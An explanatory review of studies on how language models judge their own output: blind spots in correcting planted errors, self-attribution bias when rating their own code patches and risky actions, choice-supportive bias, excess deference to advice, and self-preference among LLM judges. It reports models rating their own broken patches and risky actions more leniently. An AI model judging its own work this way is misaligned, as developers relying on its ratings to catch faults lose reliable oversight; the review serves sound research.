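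Petrova and Vejsiu's proof of the threshold reverses an inequality. The proof requires ρ + κ(1 + ρ) < 1, which gives κ < (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ), but they conclude that κ must be greater than this value. Even if they were right, the threshold would be useless for a model with a blind spot, because when ρ is 1 or more the threshold is zero or negative and any word would pass it. To show that the formula explains why "Wait" works, they assume ρ = 0.95, but by their own theory a model with that value has no blind spot. They estimate ρ at 1.22 and 1.31 for the two text models in which they report a large blind spot.

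A more basic problem is that the theory treats a model's own error as a disturbance in its activations and an outside error as text, whereas in Tsui's test both errors are text that someone else planted. Neither condition had a disturbance that the other lacked, so the growth of such a disturbance can't explain the difference between them.

The reported data also give the theory little support. Petrova and Vejsiu report a 64.5% blind spot for their four text models with no remedy applied, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 other models. But the individual rates they list for the four models average about 36%. Tsui's training experiment remains the better evidence on the cause.

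### Errors the models really made

The 64.5% figure was measured on planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. The model usually would not have made the planted error itself. Its own errors often reflect something it doesn't know, and it can't correct those even when they appear in text from outside.

Tsui therefore also took wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the model that wrote it, this time in the user's message. Because Tsui selected only errors that the models had not corrected in their own turns, the formula would give a blind spot of 100% if a model corrected any of them in the user's message. Tsui instead reports the share of errors corrected in the user's message, which ranged from 4.3 to 10.8%, depending on the model and the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B,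 for example, corrected 10.8% of 130 factual errors and 4.3% of 138 math errors.

Tsui calls these figures a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The figures don't measure how many errors the models caught because the text had moved out of the assistant turn. The models also got another attempt at each question, which will sometimes succeed by luck. One could separate the two effects by leaving the error in the assistant turn and having the user ask for a check.

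These rates are far below the 67 to 94% that Zhang and colleagues found, but Zhang's models had an easier task. They only had to answer a question about one isolated claim, whereas Tsui's had to work out the right final answer with a wrong one in their context.

### Rating its own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in software projects, and asked them to rate how correct each patch was on a scale up to 10. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

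Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same text more favorably when the context implies that the model produced it. Khullar and colleagues varied both where a patch appeared and whether it came from the model that rated it or from another model. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user message in a new context. In the other conditions, it appeared in an earlier assistant turn, after which the user asked for a rating, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. They say they tested ten models but name eleven, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

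The team used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counted as half. If two working patches get ratings of 8 and 6 and two broken ones get 7 and 3, the working patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A rater who guesses gets 0.5. A lenient rater who adds a point to every patch gets the same AUROC as before, because the measure depends only on the order of the ratings.

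When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in one reply. GPT-5 therefore failed to rank the working patch above the broken one in about 1% of pairs in the baseline, and in about 8% and 11% in the other two settings. Ratings rose most for broken patches. Many working patches already had high ratings on a scale that stops at 10, so their ratings had less room to rise, and the difference needn't mean that GPT-5 is especially lenient toward broken patches. But a developer who relies on the ratings to catch broken patches will miss more of them than in the baseline.

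In the baseline, GPT-5 judged its patches in a new context and told working ones from broken ones almost perfectly, so its earlier misjudgments weren't due to an inability to recognize its own mistakes. Still, 0.99 is surprisingly high for a rater that only reads the code, and the drop could be larger or smaller on patches that are harder to judge.

### Whether the rater changes too

Khullar and colleagues found the bias to be strongest when a model rated text it had just generated. As evidence, they compared the AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.92 with one for another model's patches, which was 0.99 even when the patch was placed in the rater's own turn. However, the raters also differed, since the lower scores come from GPT-5 rating its own patches and the 0.99 from Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 may be less prone to the bias, or better at judging these patches, whoever wrote them.

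The team's other comparison avoids this problem. Each model rated patches written by itself and by every other model, and the team recorded how much the average rating changed when the patch moved from a user message to the rater's own turn. This allows a single rater's changes to be compared across patches by different models. The increases were concentrated where the rater had written the patch. A rater's general leniency cancels out, because each figure is the difference between that rater's own average ratings. Patch quality does vary between models, and a rater has more room to raise its rating of a mediocre patch than of a good one. But this would produce larger increases for the models that wrote mediocre patches, whichever model was rating them, and wouldn't by itself explain why raters increased their ratings mainly for their own patches.

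The leniency appears to require both that the model wrote the text and that the text is in the model's own turn. Familiarity alone can't explain it, because a model's own patch is equally familiar in a user message, though familiarity may well contribute to self-preference, the tendency to favor one's own text over other people's. Putting text the model didn't write in its turn had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own text in some way, but this needn't involve knowing that they wrote it. G. and Lindsey found that models are least uncertain when they read their own answers, and a model might stay lenient as long as nothing in its turn looks out of place.

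A difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with Tsui's result, where planted text was enough to produce a large effect. Tsui's models had to stop in the middle of a reply and object without being asked, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. A model may fail to object to a planted error when it is continuing the text, but judge the same error fairly when a user asks about it.

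### Labels and reasoning

The team also had models rate how risky code and other actions were, and found that the models were similarly lenient toward their own. They used risk ratings to test the effects of labels and of reasoning.

The labels saying who wrote a patch had little effect. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the patch was labeled as its own, labeled as another model's, or left unlabeled. Moving the model's own patch into its own turn changed the ratings far more. All the labels were attached to patches in user messages. It would be at least as interesting to test a patch in the model's own turn with a message that credits it to somebody else. If the model were still lenient, the label would clearly matter little compared with placement, and if the leniency disappeared, developers would have a simple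 way to remove it.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated code, and found no consistent effect on its bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning, which they suggest may be because the text then looks less like something the model has just generated. They tested only one model in one setting, so whether more reasoning helps remains open. Their result is compatible with the near absence of a blind spot in Tsui's reasoning models, because those models have learned to stop and correct a calculation as they write, which is a different skill from grading finished work.

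### Essays and multiple-choice questions

Simpler tests gave weaker and less consistent results. In one, models rated how harmful essays about ethical questions were. The essays were the same in all conditions, and the models hadn't written them for the test. Khullar and colleagues write that shifts in the model's own favor were more common than shifts against it. But in their ranking of ten models by average shift, only three became more lenient when the context presented the essay as their own, and seven became harsher. Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted most in its own favor, by 0.74 points, while Gemma 3 27B shifted 2.42 points against itself. Both results could be true if many small shifts favored the models and a few large ones went against them. The averages show no general leniency, which fits the finding that placement has little effect on how models judge text they didn't write.

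Models' ratings of their own stories followed the same pattern as the code ratings, and the shifts tended to be largest when the same model was both author and rater.

In the multiple-choice test, a model rated every option, chose one, and rated them all again. Its rating of the chosen option rose more than its ratings of the others. This resembles choice-supportive bias, in which seeing one's own earlier choice raises confidence in it. Some questions were invented and had no right answer, so the model's knowledge could not have justified the increase on those questions. Rating all the options also guards against a simpler explanation, that a model raises its rating for any option the prompt draws attention to.

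### Moving the text to a new context

Khullar and colleagues advise developers to have models judge work in a new context, even though a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler and cheaper. They also warn against testing a model's judgment only on other people's text, where the leniency may not show up. Tsui similarly suggests passing a model's output to a different agent as outside input.

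A model may still miss an error after the text is moved, especially if other agents rework it on the way. *The Hallucination Snowball* reports a test with 346 planted errors in a chain of four agents that analyzed company finances. An error began as a wrong figure, went into a calculation, then into prose, and finally into an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72% of the errors at the first stage and 51% at the last, and about 24% reached the final output without being detected at any stage.

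## Keeping to an earlier answer about city latitudes

A language model tends to become more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when it can see that it gave that answer before, even if it has no new information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this with questions about city latitudes. They call it choice-supportive bias, a psychological term for people's tendency to view an option more favorably once they have chosen it.

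### Asking the same question twice

One of the questions asks for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak and offers 16.8 as option a and 25.3 as option b. The model has to reply with "My answer is:" and a letter. Kumaran and colleagues did not ask the model how sure it was. They read its confidence from the scores it computed for the two letters just before it produced one:

confidence in b = exp(x_b / τ) / (exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ))

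Here x_a and x_b are the scores, and a larger τ brings the two confidences closer together. The team used 40,000 other questions to choose τ so that answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, would be right about 80% of the time. The main figures are for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which got about 76% of the questions right.

The team then ran the model again with a second prompt containing the question, the model's first reply, and a new user message about another language model, the adviser. The experimenters invented this adviser, its answers and its accuracy. The message gave the adviser's answer and its accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and told the model that it could change its own answer. In half of the conditions, the first reply read "My answer is xx", and the message explained that "xx" had replaced the original letter. The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its own answer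 replaced by "xx". This made 36 conditions, each with 2,000 questions for Gemma 3 12B.

This design would not work with people, who remember what they have just answered. With "xx" in place of its answer, the model has to answer the question again from scratch. If it then picks the other option without any advice, the change comes from random sampling or the slightly different prompt.

### Fewer changes and higher confidence

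Averaged over all advice, Gemma 3 12B's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the first answer was visible and the adviser didn't disagree, the model never changed it.

A low rate of change isn't a fault in itself. The averages imply that with the answer hidden and no advice, the model switched about 12% of the time, and those switches were mostly noise. The confidence scores are better evidence of a bias. Without advice, the model's average confidence in its first choice stayed within 0.001 of its original value when the answer was hidden but rose by 0.21 when it was visible.

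That is more than double counting would produce. If a model with a confidence of 0.75 counted its own answer as an independent second opinion, its confidence would rise by 0.15, to 0.90. Gemma 3 12B apparently gave its visible answer more weight than would have been justified even if the answer had come from an independent, equally accurate model.

### How far advice should move the model

Bayes' rule says how much an opposing answer should lower the model's confidence. If c is the model's confidence in its own answer and r is the adviser's accuracy, then after the adviser disagrees, the new confidence should be

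c(1 − r) / (c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r)

Suppose the model is 0.80 confident in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says a. Either b is right and the adviser is wrong, with probability 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, or a is right and the model is wrong, with probability 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model's confidence in b should therefore fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, and it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

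If the same adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90, so disagreement should move a fairly confident model further than agreement does. In one of their regressions, Kumaran and colleagues find larger falls in confidence than rises and treat this as evidence that the model overweights opposing advice, but an ideal reasoner would also show larger falls. Their direct comparison with Bayes' rule is much better evidence of overweighting.

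The rule also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. But the prompt describes the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, so a careful reader might expect the two to share mistakes and give the adviser's agreement less weight.

### Too much weight on disagreement

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have when the adviser disagreed, but raised it only 1.1 times as much as it should have when the adviser agreed. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the correct size would take the model's confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch to an answer that is probably wrong.

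The figure of 2.58 is an average over very different cases. An adviser with 100% accuracy should bring confidence down to zero, so the model can't overreact to it. An adviser with 50% accuracy should have no effect, which makes the ratio impossible to compute, and the paper does not explain how it handles this case in the average.

A separate analysis used 10,000 questions per condition. When the model couldn't see its original answer, it switched more than half the time unless its original confidence was above 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%. Under Bayes' rule, these thresholds would be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. On a question with two options, advice that is 50% accurate is no better than a coin toss. The model still changed its answers in response to such advice, even though it was told this in the prompt.

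Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. They point out this can't be ordinary sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, because the model did not give too much weight to agreement.

The model also overweighted opposing advice when its own answer was visible, by a factor of about 2.0 after the team subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. This overweighting partly offset the boost. After opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first choice was on average 0.09 too high with the answer visible and 0.30 too low with it hidden. Hiding the answer to counter choice-supportive bias therefore left the model's average confidence further from the right level when the adviser disagreed. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so the model may have been further off on individual questions.

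### Other models

The team ran the test on four more models, with 500 questions per condition for most of them and 150 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o, so the team gave it and o1-preview answer options that were closer together. The table leaves out a small DeepSeek model that could not use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed.

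| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible | Fall in confidence compared with Bayes' rule, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

GPT-4o showed a choice-supportive bias mainly when it received no opposing advice. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and only 0.7% when they were visible. When advice opposed its answer, it changed the answer almost as often with it visible as with it hidden.

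The result for o1-preview is perhaps more surprising, since it reasons before it answers. Qwen3's thinking mode removed the effect of earlier errors in the running-sum task, and reasoning models had little trouble correcting planted errors in Tsui's test. But o1-preview kept to its visible answers about as firmly as Gemma did. A model has either roughly learned a city's latitude or it hasn't, so reasoning for longer may give it little new basis for changing its answer.

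### Copying and missing facts

A model could keep its answer by copying the letter from its earlier reply without answering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two two-digit numbers is even, a task it could always do, and replaced its reply with the wrong answer. Averaged over all the advice, the model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own right ones.

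So the model did take the question into account, but it also kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task that should have been easy. Questions about even numbers are also a lenient test, because a model that is unsure about a latitude has less reason to reject the answer letter already in its context and might copy it more often.

Another possibility is that text in the context generally outweighs knowledge the model recalls from training. To test this, the team invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible, so the bias remained even with the facts in the context. It is unclear whether the bias shrank, because the main text reports no significant difference from the original experiment, while a caption in the supplement describes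 the bias as significantly lower.

### Crediting the answer to another model

In one control, the user message attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

Where this answer appeared and how it was labelled could have separate effects. The supplement includes only the new user message, which begins "You can see above the original answer", so the answer presumably stayed in the assistant turn. If so, the label cancelled the effect of that placement. Khullar and colleagues found that labels made little difference to code ratings, but the patches they labelled were in user messages.

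An answer that stayed in the assistant turn was also as easy to copy as before, so the disappearance of the bias is stronger evidence against copying than the test with even numbers is.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model irrationally sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own. But the new message, besides attributing the answer to another model, described that model's accuracy as unknown, whereas the original message included nothing about the accuracy of the visible answer. Gemma 3 12B responded almost perfectly to agreement from an adviser whose accuracy was given, so it does not disregard other models' answers in general. It may have disregarded this one because the other model's accuracy was described as unknown.

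The way a prompt describes a source can strongly affect how a model responds to it. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave models conflicting advice from a human and another language model. When a model revised its answer, the odds that it moved toward the human's advice were about 14 times higher if the human was called an expert rather than a friend. A better control would attribute the latitude answer to another model known to be as accurate as the one being tested.

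### A drive for consistency or a cue

The paper's discussion gives two explanations. One is a drive for self-consistency, in which the model favors an answer because it is committed to it. The other is that visible answers serve as "proxies for the underlying evidence that generated them". On this view, the model treats its earlier answer as a cue, much as someone who finds "turn left at the church" in their own handwriting will probably turn left without remembering why. Fleming, one of the paper's authors, earlier proposed a similar account of how people judge their own decisions.

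The cue explanation is simpler, because it only requires the model to weigh evidence, which it has to do with advice anyway. Both explanations predict that the bias will disappear when the answer comes from a source of unknown accuracy, so that control can't decide between them. A better test would be to tell the model that its own answers to such questions are right only half the time. The visible answer would then be worthless as a cue, and any remaining bias would point to a drive for consistency.

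Even if the model is using its earlier answer as a cue, it is making a mistake, because that answer doesn't reflect any evidence hidden from it now. When its answer was hidden and it received no advice, the model recovered its original confidence from the question alone. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) asked models to give a different answer from their first without showing them the first. Many models changed their answer more often than under a neutral prompt, which is preliminary evidence that they can partly predict what they would have said. A model that can do this should learn very little from seeing its earlier answer.

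The main difficulty for the cue explanation is the size of the bias. Gemma 3 12B responded about as it should when an adviser agreed with it, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence too much, even if that answer is counted as an independent opinion. Perhaps the model overestimates its own reliability, or perhaps a real pull toward consistency adds to the effect of the cue.

### Effects on a different question

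If models were simply driven to be consistent, an earlier answer should also pull related answers into line. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models with pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Each model played an adult taking an opinion survey. Armstrong planted "Yes" or "No" as its answer to the first question and measured the effect on the second:

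κ = (log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes") − (log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No")

A positive κ means that the first answer shifts the second in the same direction. κ was usually positive in all three models without post-training. But in 15 of the 19 post-trained models, κ was negative for most pairs, so a first "Yes" usually made a second one less likely.

Some negative κ values are consistent. For example, if chess is a sport, it may not be mainly a hobby. But a 2025 version of Qwen3-4B had a positive κ for 12% of pairs in the survey and 81% when the system prompt described a helpful assistant instead. The questions were the same, so neither their meaning nor a fixed tendency toward consistency can explain the reversal.

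Armstrong also compared the models' activations after "Yes" and after "No", and found that they differed along a single direction that was largely the same across questions. Removing this direction from a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model. In two small Qwen3 models, removing it also shifted answers to questions asked on their own, even when Armstrong left the first token unchanged to limit side effects. The direction therefore seems to encode part of a general tendency to say yes or no, and some of what Armstrong calls commitment may just be the influence of the word "Yes".

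These results count against a uniform drive for consistency across questions. They are less informative about the latitude experiment, where the model answered the same question twice and the result depended on the label. Armstrong's main comparisons always presented the first answer as the model's own, so they can't show whether that attribution mattered.

### Training against the bias

In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias through further training. They used the term in its original psychological sense, the tendency to credit chosen options with better features and rejected options with worse ones. Their tests came from *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025), which found that the bias increased when agents perceived that they were in control and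 suggested that it may be weaker in larger models.

In the memory test, a model chose one of five options, each with a list of features, and then had to match the features to the options. In the evaluation test, it described neutral features of the options after making its choice, and GPT-4o scored how much each description favored or disfavored the option, on a scale from −5 to +5.

The training set had 2,500 examples. In 2,000 of them, the model assessed features of both chosen and rejected options, so that it would learn to judge a feature the same way whether or not the option had been chosen. In the other 500, it had to answer from the stated facts. The team trained GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and reported average reductions in bias of 81.5% on the memory test and 94.3% on the evaluation test.

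Before training, GPT-4o-mini's average evaluation score was 1.76 for chosen options and −2.54 for rejected ones. After training, the scores were 0.13 and −0.10, so the gap shrank from 4.30 to 0.23. The memory result is less impressive than its percentage suggests, because the model became more even-handed partly by remembering its own choice less well. Its accuracy on positive features rose from 34% to 53% for rejected options but fell from 66% to 47% for the chosen one.

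Both kinds of example were necessary. With the 2,000 paired examples alone, bias fell by 88% on the evaluation test but rose by about 20% on the memory test. Asking untrained models to reason step by step also greatly improved the average result on the evaluation test but worsened it on the memory test.

The evaluation test drew its features from product reviews and film data, so the models had not just memorized the test items. But the tests and the training examples both describe options by positive, negative and neutral features, and each result comes from 50 trials per model. A model that has learned to describe a rejected car fairly may still become too sure of a city's latitude when it sees its own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues have already measured this bias in the untrained GPT-4o, so running the trained model on their questions would directly test whether the bias remains.

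## Preferring and recognising its own writing

The biases described so far appear when the context presents an answer as the model's own. Models also seem to show self-preference, a tendency to choose their own text over text by others, or to score it higher, when they aren't told who wrote it. This differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model judges the same text differently depending on its apparent author. Self-preference matters because developers often use language models instead of people to grade answers, and a grader may have to compare its own answers with a competitor's.

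### Better writing or a biased judge

Suppose a model and a rival each answer 100 questions. The model then reads each pair of answers, with no names attached, and picks its own as the better one 78 times. This looks like favoritism, but perhaps its answer really was better in 70 of the pairs. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting one share from the other:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the model picks its own text − share in which its own text is better

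Here the result is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08, which is a net figure because a judge can err in both directions. For example, the model might have picked its own answer in 15 of the 30 pairs where the rival's answer was better, and the rival's answer in 7 of the 70 pairs where its own was better.

A model can appear to favor its own answers even when it picks them less often than other judges do. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B compared their answers to the same requests. Qwen picked its own answers in 52.3% of pairs and Llama picked Qwen's in 50.0%, which suggests a slight bias. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of pairs. Subtracting the panel's rate from Qwen's gives a self-preference of −2.2 percentage points.

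### Recognition as a cause

The best-known explanation is that models favor their own text because they recognize it. It comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which defines self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or people. The paper doesn't claim that a model needs any concept of itself to do this.

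GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. Each model was then given two summaries of the same article and asked to choose the better one or, in a separate prompt, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it was given one summary at a time and asked whether it had written it, GPT-4 answered no for almost all of them, including its own.

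The team had no human ratings of quality, so they compared the judges with one another. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, then GPT-3.5, applying the same standards, should prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3. The two confidences added up to more than 1 for each pair of models, so a shared view of quality can't explain the choices, but different tastes might. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may rate a certain style highly and therefore write in it. It would then prefer its own text because of the style, rather than because the text is its own.

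To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After training on summaries of 500 articles, the models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in proportion. Models trained on unrelated properties, such as length or the number of vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference.

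The team took this as a sign that the training procedure had not produced the link. It could also mean that the models applied one rule to both questions. A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may do so both when asked which summary is better and when asked which one is its own. The two scores would then be correlated even if recognition had no effect on preference. Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation does not prove causation.

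The researchers also labeled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled as its own, even when the label was wrong. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for these two models on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

### Familiarity and perplexity

A model could also favor text that is easy for it to predict, whoever wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

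perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}))

If the model gives every token in the text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though each token were one of four equally likely options. Models tend to have low perplexity on their own text, which fits G. and Lindsey's finding that models are least uncertain when they read their own answers.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference by comparing models' choices with human votes on pairs of replies from different models in the Chatbot Arena dataset. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its reply (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.5%). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models. In one pair, the user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's reply began with an explanation that it couldn't see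 the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5's contained only the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 chose its own.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they tested favored the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not one of the replies was their own. They conclude that self-preference comes from familiarity and has little to do with authorship.

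The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they had no access to its perplexity values. Even for these older models, familiarity can be only part of the explanation. OASST-Pythia-12B, one of the open models, favored predictable text more than people did but slightly undervalued its own replies.

When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B without post-training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. This version had not been trained as an assistant, so a learned assistant identity is unlikely to explain its bias. Familiarity and self-recognition could each explain the drop, because rewriting makes the model's text both less familiar to it and harder for it to recognise as its own.

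### Judges that can't tell which answer is better

In the same study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had a self-preference of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The small model may not favor its own answers at all. If its answers were better in only 8% of pairs and it chose at random, it would pick its own half the time and have a self-preference of 42 points.

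Stronger models can also pick their own wrong answers over right ones on hard questions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers and looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution to a math problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own in 86% of cases. This doesn't show that the model picked those solutions because they were its own, since a model that has made a mistake in a calculation may accept the same mistake in anybody's work.

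Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took the pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse and replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. The rate at which the judge picks the substitute shows how often it makes this kind of error when neither answer is its own. In the example of 100 questions, the model picked its own answer in 15 of the 30 pairs where that answer was worse. If it also picked the substitute in 15 of them, those errors would not be evidence of self-preference.

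Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in earlier studies exceeded this control, the rate at which a model favors other models' inferior answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B favored its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, and other models' inferior answers just as often. No self-preference remained on the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary with an average probability of 49%, compared with 67% for other models' inferior summaries. This comparison removes much of the support for the most influential result in the field, though it covers only 59 summaries and relies on GPT-5 to decide which were inferior.

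Some self-preference remained after the control, mostly in larger models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B favored its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 23 points, and Qwen2.5-72B by 19. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists. Their control could also remove some of the effect of familiarity, because a judge may find a substitute answer from a related model almost as easy to predict as its own. The subtraction would then cancel a bias toward familiar text, so the 10.4% is better read as an estimate of how much models favor their own text in particular.

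It is also unclear whether letting a judge reason first helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced the harmful kind of self-preference, but the benefit was inconsistent under Roytburg and colleagues' control, and some Qwen models became more biased.

### Choices without a writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 sets of 20 story elements, chosen from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. All ten then rated all 300 sets on a seven-point scale without being told which model had chosen each one. Although the wording could not reveal which model had chosen a set, a simple classifier identified the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

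Seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's sets highly. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. Individual judges still differed considerably, so the average may combine some that favored their own sets with others that did the reverse.

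The average preference for a model's own choices disappeared when every sentence came from the same list. Chae and colleagues argue that this counts against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own choices should be familiar to it. But using the same list removes differences in style, and with them most of what perplexity measures, so the result fits the familiarity explanation at least as well.

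### Asking models whether they wrote a text

If recognition were the main cause of self-preference, models should be able to recognize their own text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all 2,000 texts and said whether it had written each one. Since each model had written a tenth of the texts, a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time.

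Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and no model exceeded 90%. Some models, including GPT-5, almost never labelled a text as their own, while others did so far too often. The lowest score on the long texts was 11.4%, which is possible only if the model labelled most of the other models' texts as its own.

In a second task, the models chose each text's author from a list of all ten models. They were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. At most five of the ten ever named themselves. This may be because the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude in their reasoning. GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet.

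Bai and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main reason for self-preference. Their results show that models can't reliably report which texts they wrote, but a model may respond differently to its own text without being able to report this. In the earlier study, GPT-4 could often pick its own summary out of a pair but denied writing almost any summary it saw alone. A yes/no answer depends on how readily the model says "yes" as well as on whether it can tell texts apart. Comparing its confidence in "yes" for its own texts and for others' would separate these two factors.

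### Disowning an inserted word

Models recognise their own writing better when they can compare a reply with what they were about to write. Lindsey tested this in an introspection study that Anthropic announced in October 2025, by inserting an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's turn. When asked about the word in the next turn, the model disowned it as an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test but added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared. The visible conversation was the same, but the model now accepted the word as one it had intended. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly. As in G. and Lindsey's haggis test, the model's answer depended on its earlier internal state rather than on where the word really came from.

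This doesn't conflict with the failures in *Know Thyself?*, where the model was given text to examine and had no preceding activations from its own attempt to write it. Even within a conversation, the ability is limited. Wang and colleagues planted opinions in Claude Opus 4.5's turns, and the model missed most of them.

The comparison may also be fairly crude. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used open models to repeat Lindsey's related test of detecting planted concepts. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often guessed a common, concrete one instead. A model might likewise disown "bread" using only a signal that the word was unexpected. Recognition of this kind would be close to familiarity, since both depend on how predictable the text is to the model.

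### Giving a model another identity

Lehr and colleagues measured a different kind of self-preference that doesn't involve the model's own writing. They gave models pleasant words such as "love" and unpleasant ones such as "war", and asked them to write one of two names, for example GPT or Gemini, after each word. A model with no preference would match its own name with pleasant words and its rival's with unpleasant ones about half the time.

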